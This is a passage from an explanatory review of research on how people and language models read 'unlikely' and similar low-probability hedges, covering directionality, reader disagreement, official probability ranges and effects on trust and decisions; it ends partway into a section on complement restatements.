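# How people and AI systems understand "unlikely" and other low-likelihood hedges

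## What is a low-likelihood hedge, and when is it positive or negative?

A verbal probability is a word or phrase that states how probable something is, such as "likely" or "almost certain". A low-likelihood hedge is a verbal probability that puts an event below an even chance, such as "unlikely" or "a small chance". Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts often use these phrases instead of numbers. AI systems use them too, such as when they tell users that a medicine, a command or a plan "is unlikely to cause harm". Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people interpret these phrases. Most of the tests on language models, the text-producing programs behind AI assistants, date from 2024 or later.

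Studies of both people and models examine whether they understand negatively worded hedges, such as "unlikely", less consistently than positively worded ones. Consistency here means how closely different readers, models or repeated trials agree on what a phrase means. The answer depends a good deal on which positive wording "unlikely" is compared with.

### Three rewordings of one sentence

The sentence "this is unlikely to cause harm" has three possible positive versions: "this is likely to cause harm", "there is a small chance of harm" and "this is likely to be safe". Researchers have compared "unlikely" with all three, and each comparison tests something different.

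"Likely" and "unlikely" form a mirror pair, two phrases at opposite ends of the scale. They aren't interchangeable, since "likely to cause harm" reports a much larger risk than "unlikely to cause harm", but comparing them can show whether people treat the two ends of the scale symmetrically. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, took people's readings of "very likely" and "very unlikely" in sentences about climate change and subtracted each "very unlikely" reading from 100%. If the two phrases were exact mirrors, the two sets of numbers would match. But the probability and the wording change together in this design, so if readings of "unlikely" vary more, the cause could be the negative prefix or the low probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, also compared mirror pairs, but in 19 language models and using bare words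 with no event attached.

A matched pair is two phrases that convey roughly the same probability but differ in the direction of their wording, such as "unlikely" and "a small chance". Comparing them isolates the effect of negative wording, provided the match is good. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave one group of British participants a forecast with "it is unlikely" and another group the same forecast with "there is a small possibility". The first group's average reading was 24% and the second's was 19%. With 481 participants, this small gap was statistically reliable, so even a careful match can leave some difference in probability.

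A complement restatement describes the same risk by giving the likelihood of the opposite event. For example, "likely to be safe" restates "unlikely to cause harm". In another experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, some forecasts described warming of more than 2°C as unlikely and others described warming of less than 2°C as likely, which is equivalent for practical purposes. "Safe" and "causes harm" are less exact opposites, because a reader may think "safe" also rules out dangers the writer never considered.

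Studies often make only one of these comparisons, which limits what a writer can learn from them. For example, evidence that people agree less on "unlikely" than on "likely" doesn't support changing "unlikely" to "a small chance of harm" in a safety warning, because that advice requires evidence from matched pairs.

### Directionality and how to test for it

"Unlikely" and "a small chance" differ in directionality. A phrase is positive if it points the reader to the event happening and negative if it points to the event not happening, whatever number it suggests. According to *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), positive phrases imply that the probability is above 0, and negative phrases imply that it is below 1. Both are true of any uncertain event, so a speaker can nearly always choose between them, and can describe a low probability positively ("there is a small chance") or a high one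 negatively ("not quite sure").

Researchers usually test a phrase by asking people to finish a sentence. Given "There is a chance of flood, because …", most people supply a reason for the flood, such as heavy rain. Given "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because …", they supply a reason against it. Researchers classify the phrase as positive or negative by the kind of reason people give. In the first of their 2025 experiments, Juanchich and colleagues asked 301 people to choose between a reason for a flood (the area is close to the river) and a reason against it (the area is far from the river). The share choosing the reason against was 91% for "unlikely", 86% for "the likelihood is low", 43% for "there is a small probability" and 21% for "there is a small possibility". The average probability people assigned to each phrase was between 15% and 19%, and the differences were not statistically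 significant.

"The likelihood is low" therefore counts as negative, although it contains no "not" or "un-". Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, suggests a reason. "A small probability" conveys that a probability exists, but moving the adjective to the end ("the probability is small") shifts the emphasis to how small it is. Teigen offered this as an informal observation. The flood experiment is consistent with it but doesn't quite prove it, because the noun changed along with the grammar. The noun probably matters little, though. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, found no reliable difference in direction among "a small probability", "a small likelihood" and "a small chance".

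That 2020 study used a variant of the test in which participants rated the coherence of ready-made sentences from 1 to 5, instead of choosing a reason. For example, one sentence said Anna was unlikely to pass a test because she had skipped her classes, and another gave a reason in her favour. The researchers then subtracted the rating for the reason against from the rating for the reason in favour. On this measure, even "a small likelihood" leaned towards the event not happening, though less strongly than "unlikely" did. At the very bottom of the scale, in the version about Anna's test, "exceptionally unlikely" and "an exceptionally small probability" did not differ reliably. So it is safer to describe "a small chance" as more positive than "unlikely" than to call it positive outright, and the contrast may fade for the rarest harms.

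Teigen describes two other tests. The first is to add "very", which makes a positive word more probable ("very likely") and a negative word less probable ("very unlikely"). This works for simple words but fails for the phrases that matter most here. A very small possibility is less than a small one, so the test would make "a small possibility" negative, yet about four in five participants in the flood experiment gave it a reason in favour. The second test is to ask about consequences. A tennis player who "has a chance" of winning may be hopeful, while one whose win is "uncertain" should prepare to lose. Numbers are harder to classify than words. According to Teigen, people who completed sentences about a "30% chance" of success gave reasons in favour about as often as reasons against.

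### Direction is separate from desirability

"Negative" invites a misunderstanding, because it can also mean "bad". Directionality concerns whether the phrase points towards the event or away from it. Whether anyone wants the event is a separate matter, and the two combine freely:

| | Harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | "Harm is likely": positive direction, bad news | "Recovery is likely": positive direction, good news |
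| Unlikely | "Harm is unlikely": negative direction, good news | "Recovery is unlikely": negative direction, bad news |

"Unlikely to cause harm", in the lower left cell, is a negative phrase that reassures. "A high risk of death" is the reverse, a positive phrase about an unwelcome event. Some words convey both direction and whether the event is unwelcome. "Risk" fits only unwanted events, so "a small risk of harm" and "a small chance of harm" have the same direction but differ in tone.

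If an experiment pairs "unlikely" only with harm, every "unlikely" statement is also good news, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of good news. Pairing both "likely" and "unlikely" with both good and bad outcomes solves this problem. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, did so with an intelligence forecast in which half of a group of displaced civilians were "likely" or "unlikely" to "survive" or "die". Smithson and colleagues recommended a related design, crossing "likely" and "unlikely" with an event and its absence, after noticing that some of their own negative sentences were double negatives. One called it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Any trouble readers had with such a sentence may have come from the second negation but been attributed to "very unlikely".

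The complement restatement, "likely to be safe," removes the negative word and is positive about safety, but it still draws the reader's attention to harm not happening. Juanchich and colleagues found this when they compared several wordings of one forecast. "Unlikely" to reach 3°C and "likely" not to reach 3°C both drew attention to the temperature staying lower, while "a small probability" of reaching 3°C drew attention to the rise.

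### Hedges about events and hedges about answers

An AI system that says "this dose is unlikely to cause harm" is hedging an event. The sentence means that harm follows in a minority of cases, and a perfectly informed speaker could say the same. A system that says "I'm not sure, but this dose is harmless" is hedging its answer. The dose either is or is not harmless, but the system may be wrong about which, and the user could look it up.

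English marks the difference only loosely. Teigen contrasts "it is uncertain", which places the doubt in the world, with "I am uncertain", which places it in the speaker. He also cites Ülkümen and colleagues (2016), who searched two volumes of the *New York Times* and found that writers attached numbers much more often to words like "likely" and "chance" than to words like "sure" and "certain". Writers used "sure" and "certain" more for subjective judgments and for past events that someone could know about. People also give different numbers for the personal and impersonal forms. In research by Løhre and Teigen (2016), people would call themselves 70% certain that a competitor would win a race while estimating that "it is 60% certain".

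Organisations that write about risk professionally separate likelihood from confidence. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) gave the UN climate panel's report writers one scale for likelihood and another for confidence in a finding, and told them not to interpret confidence as a probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, goes further and bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely."

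Research on language models often blurs this distinction because "likely" can be used in either sense. In *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve mathematics, science and medical problems and to mark their answers with words such as "likely" and "possible". They fitted a number to each word based on how often the answers marked with it were correct. If a model were right on 85 of every 100 answers it marked "likely", the method would give "likely" a value near 85%, apart from some smoothing across similar words. These values help catch wrong answers, but they measure the model's accuracy and don't show how large a risk the same model has in mind when it calls harm "unlikely".

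### Three faults that look alike

Researchers usually study what a hedge means to people by asking for a number. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) gives the standard form of the task, in which participants read "It is possible that the battery will last 2 hours" and state the probability that it will. Suppose an AI system estimates a 20% risk of harm and writes "unlikely", and five users each state the probability they think it means. There are two ways the communication can go wrong and one way the estimate itself can.

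Readers can disagree with one another. If the five readings are 5, 10, 15, 25 and 45%, they average the intended 20%, but one reader sees a negligible risk and another sees nearly even odds.

Readers can agree with each other about what a hedge means and still be wrong on average. If a writer means about 20% and five readers take the hedge to mean 34, 35, 36, 37 and 38%, the readers nearly agree, but their average is about 16 points too high. Psychologists call an estimate regressive when it lies closer to 50% than the writer intended.

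The writer's own estimate can also be wrong. For example, all five users might read "unlikely" as 20%, as the system meant it, but harm follows in 40 of every 100 such cases. Different wording would not correct the estimate. ODNI's directive requires analysts to judge well and to make sure the customer receives the message they meant to send.

Disagreement and average error are hard to separate in practice, because on a scale with fixed ends the spread of readings depends partly on their average. Readings that average 10% have little room below them, while readings that average 30% can spread both ways. Smithson and colleagues therefore modelled the readings with a beta distribution, a curve confined between 0 and 1 whose variance is μ(1 − μ)/(φ + 1). Here μ is the average reading and φ is a precision parameter, which is higher when readers agree more. If φ stays at 9 and the average rises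 from 0.10 to 0.30, the standard deviation grows from about 9.5 to about 14.5 percentage points. Someone comparing only the raw spreads would mistake this growth for extra disagreement. Estimating μ and φ separately shows whether a negative phrase lowers agreement beyond what its shifted average explains.

### Official ranges for "unlikely" and "likely"

Whether readers are "wrong on average" also depends on the standard. When the writer's intended number is unknown, researchers often fall back on a numerical guideline, an official table that assigns a probability range to each phrase. Three of the best known give these ranges:

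| Guideline | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (2010) | 0–33% | 66–100% |
| US intelligence, ICD 203 (2015) | 20–45% | 55–80% |
| NATO (2016) | 10–40% | 60–90% |

The NATO row comes from NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), which a standards catalogue now lists as inactive. In the US and NATO rows, the two ranges mirror each other exactly around 50%, and the IPCC's two ranges are off by one percentage point. The committees that wrote the tables therefore assumed the symmetry that mirror-pair studies test.

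The tables define "unlikely" differently. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" under the US intelligence directive, an "even chance" under the NATO doctrine and "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. A 15% chance is "unlikely" under the IPCC and NATO tables but "very unlikely" under the US directive. Only chances from 20% to 33% are "unlikely" in all three. The IPCC's ranges also overlap by design, so a 5% event is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

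These differences can reverse which group of readers scores higher. One common score, which Mandel and Irwin used alongside two others, is the share of readers whose best estimate falls inside the official range. Against the IPCC's range, the five scattered readers above score four out of five and the five near-unanimous readers score zero. Against the US range, the scattered readers score two and the near-unanimous readers score five.

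## Do people agree less on "unlikely" than on "likely"?

In the two most directly relevant experiments, readers disagreed considerably more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely". In a much larger online quiz from 2026, the difference was small. All three studies compare opposites, so the negative words also name lower probabilities, and it remains unclear why readers disagree more about them.

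### Climate sentences and 223 readers

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether the public reads the IPCC's probability phrases as the panel intends, but its data also bear on whether people agree less on "unlikely" than on "likely". In the experiment, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students, read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each. For every sentence, participants used sliders to give their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. A control group saw only the sentences, a second group could open the IPCC's table of ranges, and two more groups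 saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

Most readings fell closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median best estimate was 67% for "likely" and 86% for "very likely", but 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

Budescu and colleagues had not compared positive with negative phrases, but Smithson noticed in their graphs that readings of the negative ones seemed to vary more, and joined them in reanalysing the data. In the control group, the mean best reading was 81% for "very likely" and 35% for "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as less than 10%. (Smithson and colleagues report the second figure as 65%, because they subtracted each reading from 100%.) The two means would add up to 100% if people read the phrases as exact mirror images. They add up to about 116%, a complementarity gap of about 16 points.

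This shift alone would make the readings of "very unlikely" more spread out, so Smithson and colleagues used beta regression to separate its effect from real disagreement. They fitted one equation for the mean, μ, and another for the precision, φ, with the wording, the group and the kind of estimate (lowest, best or highest) as predictors in both. If φ were 5 for both phrases, the two control-group means would produce standard deviations of about 16 points for "very likely" and 19 points for "very unlikely". The test is whether the readings of "very unlikely" are more spread out than their mean alone would make them.

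People agree less on "unlikely" than on "likely". The coefficients that Smithson and colleagues report imply a precision of about 4.5 for the control group's best estimates of "very likely" and about 2.3 for "very unlikely", which correspond to standard deviations of about 17 and 26 points. If "very unlikely" had the same precision as "very likely", its standard deviation would be about 20 points, so the difference in means explains a little over a third of the gap and lower agreement explains the rest. These figures describe the spread that remains after the model adjusts for readers who lean towards extreme or moderate numbers in general.

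The effect was weaker for one of the three estimates. Control-group readers disagreed only slightly more about the highest probability they would accept for "very unlikely" than about the lowest they would accept for "very likely", and the difference could be due to chance. Readers disagreed widely about both limits. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of readers accepted a probability above 80% for "very unlikely", and at least a quarter accepted one below 50% for "very likely".

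In a longer 2012 version of the analysis, Smithson and colleagues added the "likely" and "unlikely" sentences and again found that participants disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely" and gave it numbers closer to 50%. They found a similar pattern when the same participants put numbers on the phrases on their own.

### Intelligence forecasts and 924 readers

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found the same extra disagreement with different readers and a different subject. Their 924 participants, over half of them from Australia, read eight statements from US intelligence reports, two for each of the same four phrases. One statement said that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave minimum, best and maximum estimates of the probability the report writers had in mind. The study mainly compared ways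 of displaying the official numerical ranges, so about three quarters of the participants had some access to them.

Readers agreed less on "unlikely" than on "likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates was 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely", and 21.1 for "very unlikely" and 12.9 for "very likely". Position on the scale can't explain this difference. The mean readings of "unlikely" and "likely" were 29% and 73%, almost equally far from opposite ends of the scale, so both words had almost the same room to vary.

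Wintle and colleagues also measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official US range. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. Overlap was lowest for "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". This is weaker evidence of disagreement among readers than the spread of their best estimates, because overlap also depends on where the official range lies.

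Wintle and colleagues did not find that negative phrases drew readings closer to 50%. An earlier survey by Budescu's team, whose means they quote, shows little sign of it either. People in that survey barely distinguished the two words, reading "unlikely" as 44% and "likely" as 54% on average, but both readings were about equally close to 50%. Two separate samples therefore support the claim that readers disagree more about negative phrases, while the claim that they also read them as closer to 50% rests mainly on the 223 people in Illinois.

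### Bare phrases and 5,174 readers

Kucharski ran the largest recent check, an online quiz described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and released the data in 2026. Participants first chose which phrase in each pair conveyed the higher probability. They then gave each of 19 phrases a number from 0 to 100, with no event attached. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the mean and standard deviation for each phrase from all 5,174 participants' answers. The table shows some of these results beside those of Wintle and colleagues. The last column gives the precision φ, calculated from each mean and standard deviation, and higher values mean closer agreement.

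| Data | Phrase | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues, in sentences | Likely | 73 | 13.0 | 11 |
| | Unlikely | 29 | 20.7 | 4 |
| Thimons, no sentence | Likely | 73 | 10.3 | 18 |
| | Unlikely | 19 | 11.3 | 11 |
| | Highly likely | 85 | 10.9 | 10 |
| | Highly unlikely | 9 | 12.4 | 4 |
| | Probable | 71 | 12.0 | 13 |
| | Improbable | 13 | 11.6 | 8 |

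In the quiz, the standard deviation for "unlikely" was only one point larger than for "likely". The middle 80% of answers ran from 5% to 30% for "unlikely" and from 60% to 85% for "likely", a 25-point range for each. "Improbable" had a slightly smaller standard deviation than "probable".

These raw figures slightly understate how much people disagree about the negative words. Quiz participants placed "unlikely" 19 points from the bottom of the scale and "likely" 27 points from the top, so "unlikely" had less room to vary and should have had the smaller spread. After allowing for this, precision is lower for the negative word in every pair, which is consistent with the two experiments. But a writer choosing a word cares about how far apart readers' interpretations are, and a one-point difference in standard deviation would hardly matter.

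The quiz difference may be so small for several reasons. The participants were mostly fluent in English and highly educated, and Thimons suspects that many meet such phrases at work. They had also just put phrases in order in the first part of the quiz. Finally, they saw the phrases without sentences that they could misunderstand, although the Illinois participants disagreed more about negative phrases even without sentences. People in the quiz read "unlikely" as further from 50% than "likely", which gave a complementarity gap of about −8 points, so the results don't support the idea that negative words draw readings towards the middle.

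Pooling the older studies is little help in deciding whether people agree less on "unlikely" than on "likely". In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) combined 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, with "likely" in 18 sets of results and "unlikely" in 14. They estimated an average meaning for each of 35 phrases, from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", and found that the averages differed significantly between studies for 29 of them. Those differences can come from the studies' languages, professions or questions, and readers within each study could disagree widely about "unlikely" even if the studies' averages matched. Vogel and colleagues did not compare the spread of positive and negative phrases. Their data would be a poor basis for that comparison, because where a study gave no standard deviation, they filled in the average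 from the others.

### Double negatives and unequal sentences

The double negatives that Smithson and colleagues noticed could account for some of the extra disagreement. The IPCC rarely uses negative phrases. In *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, a Shaping Tomorrow's World blog post on the reanalysis, Smithson counted 63 probability phrases in the 2007 report, of which 53 were "likely" or "very likely" and only six were negative. So to get equal numbers of positive and negative phrases, Budescu and colleagues had replaced "likely" or "very likely" with its opposite in four sentences. Some of the resulting sentences were hard to follow, such as one with the phrase "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming".

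Three of the six negative sentences were double negatives of this kind, including two of the three "unlikely" sentences. The third "unlikely" sentence, about "factors other than" human influence, was nearly as awkward. Smithson wrote that the double negatives looked more confusing than any other combination in the data.

Double negatives probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no second negative, and Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that shared a phrase. The reanalysis also allows a rough check on one double negative. Smithson and colleagues paired the statement that heat waves are very likely to become more frequent with the statement that they are very unlikely not to. Participants' best estimates for the two added up to 112% on average, instead of 100%. If they typically put the "very likely" statement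 at about 82%, they put the double negative at about 30%, close to the average for all the "very unlikely" sentences. So the second negative doesn't seem to have changed the average much, although it may have widened the spread. The strongest evidence is the task without sentences, in which the Illinois participants still agreed less about the negative phrases.

Both experiments also attached the positive and negative phrases to different events, so differences between the events could be mistaken for differences between the words. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave the same word, "likely", significantly higher numbers in a sentence that referred vaguely to "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a specific rise in sea level. Wintle and colleagues used only two statements per phrase, so a single statement that divided readers for reasons unrelated to the phrase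 could have strongly affected the result.

Smithson and colleagues recommended pairing each of "likely" and "unlikely" with both an event and its absence. This design would deal with both problems, but neither Wintle and colleagues nor Kucharski used it.

### Readers who reverse the scale

Some of the extra spread may come from people who misread "unlikely" as "likely" or move the slider to the wrong end. Even a few such answers would raise the standard deviation a lot, because they are so far from the rest.

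People do make mistakes like this. In *Lost in translation*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked people in a London park to put numbers on the IPCC's phrases, and overheard one participant choose a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded very positive. Kucharski explains in the notes to his *CAPphrase* quiz data that he removes answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, partly because some people may have taken "highly unlikely" for "highly likely". That rule would remove any answer above about 59% for "highly unlikely". Thimons's figures include every answer, so they still contain any such mistakes.

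The quiz figures seem to include a few extreme answers. "Highly unlikely" and "remote chance" have the same median, 5%, and the middle 80% of answers runs from 1% to 20% for both. Yet the standard deviation is 12.4 points for "highly unlikely" and 9.9 for "remote chance". Since most answers for the two phrases are so similar, the difference must come from the extremes. About one person in 100 answering near 90% would be enough to produce it.

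The same arithmetic fits the results of Wintle and colleagues. When participants rated the phrases without a sentence, their mean reading of "unlikely" was 22%. Suppose that eight in nine readers of the intelligence statements also averaged 22%, and that the other one in nine read the word as "likely" and averaged 73%. Suppose also that each group's readings had a standard deviation of 13 points, the same as for "likely". The overall standard deviation would then be about 21 points and the mean about 28%. The observed values were 20.7 points and 29%.

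Reversals might also explain why two accounts of the Illinois data differ. In his blog post, Smithson described the medians for "very likely" and the reverse-scored "very unlikely" as fairly similar, but Budescu and colleagues published medians of 86% and 33%, which are far from symmetrical. They averaged each person's answers to the three sentences before taking the median. Someone who answers 10%, 10% and 85% has an average of 35%, so occasional reversals by many people could shift the published medians while leaving the median of the individual answers nearly unchanged. However, Budescu and colleagues described each person's estimates as stable from sentence to sentence, which counts against this explanation.

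All of this is conjecture. The calculations show only that reversals could produce the observed figures, and a broad group of readers who take "unlikely" to mean 40% or 50% could produce similar ones. None of these researchers reports how many answers were reversed. Anyone could count them in the public quiz data, because each person rated all 19 phrases. For example, someone who gives "highly unlikely" 90% and "almost no chance" 2% has almost certainly misread one of them.

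If reversals cause the extra disagreement, most readers agree about "unlikely" roughly as well as about "likely", and a small minority understands the opposite of what the writer meant. Otherwise, "unlikely" is vaguer than "likely" for everyone.

### Why a negative word might be vaguer

Wintle and colleagues suggest two explanations of the second kind. One is that a negative phrase draws attention to the event not happening "without actually naming it", which gives readers less to picture. They may then be less sure which number fits, so their answers vary more. The flood experiment by Juanchich and colleagues gave results consistent with this for a matched pair of phrases. Answers had a standard deviation of 13.3 points for "unlikely" and 8.2 for "a small probability".

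The other explanation is that people get less practice at judging how often "unlikely" events occur, because they notice things that happen more than things that don't. But this should make people disagree about any phrase for a low probability, whether or not it is negative, and the quiz results don't fit this well. Three of the quiz's phrases had a median of 10%, but the standard deviation was 11.6 points for "improbable", 10.2 for "chances are slight" and 8.1 for "little chance". Rare events are equally hard to observe whichever phrase people read, so experience alone can't explain why they agreed more about "little chance".

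Those three phrases are also hard to explain with the attention account. Most people in the flood experiment treated "the likelihood is low" as a reason to expect no flood. "Chances are slight" resembles that phrase, and "little chance" probably works the same way. If so, all three phrases direct attention away from the event, yet people agreed least about the one with a negative prefix. Nobody has tested the direction of these phrases on the quiz participants, and the differences are only a few points. Still, they hint that the prefix itself causes some of the disagreement. That would also fit with reversals, since a hurried reader can overlook an "im-" or "un-", but "little chance" has no prefix to miss.

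### "Possible" divides readers more

People disagree far more about some positive phrases than about "unlikely". The four phrases with the largest standard deviations in the quiz were all positive: "realistic possibility" (20.5 points), "could happen" (18.2), "might happen" (17.7) and "may happen" (17.0). The largest for a negative phrase was 12.4, for "highly unlikely". The middle 80% of answers for "realistic possibility" ran from 25% to 80%. Kucharski notes that the official British definition is 40% to 50%.

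In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz compared the averages from 20 studies and found modest variation for most phrases. They singled out "possible" because it meant distinctly different things to different people. The word is compatible with almost any probability above zero, so one reader may take "harm is possible" to mean only that nobody can rule it out, while another takes it to mean a serious prospect of harm.

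Part of the spread arises because these phrases are near the middle of the scale. After adjusting for position, the precision of "realistic possibility" is about 5, close to the 4 for "highly unlikely". But people can still agree on a phrase in the middle, as they did on "about even", which had a standard deviation of only 3.7 points, the smallest in the quiz. Replacing "harm is unlikely" with "harm is possible" would remove the negative word but would probably make readers disagree more.

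The pattern also depends on the language. Harris and colleagues gave the IPCC's phrases to students, and then to people in parks, in both Britain and China. In both Chinese samples, the high-probability words were the most problematic. The median reading of "likely" was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". The Chinese version of the IPCC report translates "likely" as *kěnéng*, which can also mean "possible", and Harris and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese speakers used it for probabilities from 20% to 95%. Among the people in parks, readings of the low-probability phrases varied more in Britain than in China. The report's translation of "unlikely" literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students read it as 0%, so Harris and colleagues substituted their own translation before comparing the two countries.

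## What does "unlikely" convey besides a number?

People take more from "unlikely" than a number. Two phrases can suggest the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people to advise a migraine patient who was considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said she should try it, but only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help said the same. Teigen and Brun took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%.

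A third group saw only a numerical probability, and 58% of them recommended the treatment. So people were more likely to recommend it after reading the positive phrase than after seeing the number, and less likely after reading the negative phrase.

### Same odds, different advice

In his career lecture, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) described an early demonstration with two economic forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said this was "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster was more right. Two thirds chose the one who had said "possible", although that forecaster had apparently thought the event less probable.

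In *Verbal probabilities: a question of frame?*, Teigen and Brun (2003) also found a difference between positive and negative phrases that people read as equally probable. Participants rated the positive phrases as more optimistic when the outcome was good, and as more correct when the outcome happened.

"Unlikely" seems to work in a similar way, though it isn't one of these phrases. In four experiments with 201 to 696 participants each, people read a hypothetical financial expert's forecast in words or as a number. When the probability was low, they interpreted the words more pessimistically than the equivalent numbers. The proposed reason is that "likely" and a high percentage both point towards the event, whereas "unlikely" points away from it more strongly than a low percentage does. Participants also inferred a recommendation from the forecast, and these inferences statistically accounted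 for how the use of words or numbers affected their decisions.

If people respond differently to "unlikely" than to a number, the cause could be its negative wording or simply that it is a word. To separate these explanations, Juanchich and colleagues (2020) compared the IPCC's negative phrases with positive ones such as "a small probability". They first asked 196 Americans and 198 British students what numbers the phrases meant, and found no reliable difference between "unlikely" and "a small probability". In a separate computer game, 55 people chose to evacuate more often when landslide forecasts used the positive phrases. When asked to imagine that a community had stayed put and been hit by a landslide, they also blamed the forecaster less and trusted the forecaster more if the forecast had used positive phrases. Yet they rated the negative phrases as more useful for making the decision,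 except at medium probabilities.

People may read "unlikely" as advice. Teigen describes an investment study in which people rated a message with "unlikely" as clearer than one with a 25% chance. The researchers concluded that words make the implied recommendation clearer, while numbers make the probability clearer.

### Does "unlikely" suggest that scientists disagree?

The largest set of matched-pair tests is in the 2025 paper by Juanchich and colleagues, which reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. Six are in the main text, and the other two used a wider range of phrases and gave similar results.

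Participants in the first two experiments put a number on a phrase and chose a reason for or against expecting a flood. They also imagined a televised round-table at which one climate scientist says, for example, "It is unlikely that temperature will rise 3 degrees Celsius", and judged whether that scientist agreed with the others. Finally, they looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and picked a value to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by … metres".

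| Experiment and phrase | Mean probability | Chose a reason against the event | Thought the scientist agreed | Thought the scientist disagreed | Picked a value outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 15% | 53% | 61% |
| 1: The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| 1: A small probability | 15% | 43% | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| 1: A small possibility | 15% | 21% | 34% | 22% | 23% |
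| 2: Unlikely | 24% | 97% | 22% | 48% | 60% |
| 2: A small possibility | 19% | 20% | 47% | 22% | 11% |

The remaining participants in the round-table task said it was impossible to tell.

The small differences in mean probability can't explain these results. People gave "unlikely" slightly higher numbers than "a small possibility", so if they were responding only to the probability, "unlikely" should have made them slightly more ready to think of reasons for a flood.

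People agree less about the number behind a negative phrase like "unlikely", but the table shows that they can still agree about its direction. More than nine in ten agreed about the direction of "unlikely", while "a small probability" split them 43% to 57%. Teigen also said in his lecture that verbal probabilities may be vague about numbers but are not vague about direction. Replacing "unlikely" with "a small probability" might therefore bring readers' numbers closer together but divide them over the direction. "A small possibility" divides them much less over direction.

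A phrase's direction doesn't fully predict whether people infer disagreement. "The likelihood is low" was almost as negative as "unlikely" on the flood task, but 35% of participants thought the scientist using it disagreed with colleagues, compared with 53% for "unlikely". The groups had only about 75 people each, so this gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, it may be because the prefix "un-" sounds more like a denial than "low" does.

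A round-table may also encourage people to imagine opponents, so in experiment 3 Juanchich and colleagues gave 414 people newspaper headlines instead, and asked how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast. For a headline about Australia becoming 2 degrees warmer by 2050, people expected more agreement with "there is a small possibility" than with "it is unlikely", by 1.17 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of wording. For a headline about rainfall in Africa falling by 20%, the difference was only 0.21 standard deviations. Participants also thought the Australian forecast rested on less scientific evidence when it used "unlikely", but there was no reliable difference for the African one.

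### Prior beliefs

The gap between the two headlines points to a problem with the question. A reader convinced that Australia will get warmer may assume that most scientists would reject the claim that warming is "unlikely". A low answer would then reflect that reader's opinion of the claim, and wouldn't show that "unlikely" generally suggests dissent.

In Experiment 6, Juanchich and colleagues asked 873 people how much climate change they expected, then showed them forecasts based on either low greenhouse gas emissions or current trends. In the low-emissions version, it was "unlikely", or there was "a small probability", that warming in the UK would exceed 2.3°C by 2100. In the current-trends version, the figure was 4.1°C. Compared with "a small probability", "unlikely" reduced perceived agreement and perceived evidence for the 2.3°C forecast, but not reliably for the 4.1°C one. Participants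 generally expected more than 2.3°C of warming, so calling that unlikely contradicted them. For winter rainfall, a less familiar subject, the wording had no reliable overall effect on either judgment.

"Unlikely" seems to make a forecast sound disputed mainly when readers already expect the event. Prior belief doesn't fully explain this, because "a small probability" of exceeding 2.3°C conveys about the same odds and should contradict the same readers just as much, yet people objected more to "unlikely." They may take "unlikely" as a denial that the event will happen and "a small probability" as an admission that it might.

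### Restating the risk through the opposite event

Experiments 4 and 5 tested complement restatements, which call the opposite event likely, and got different results.

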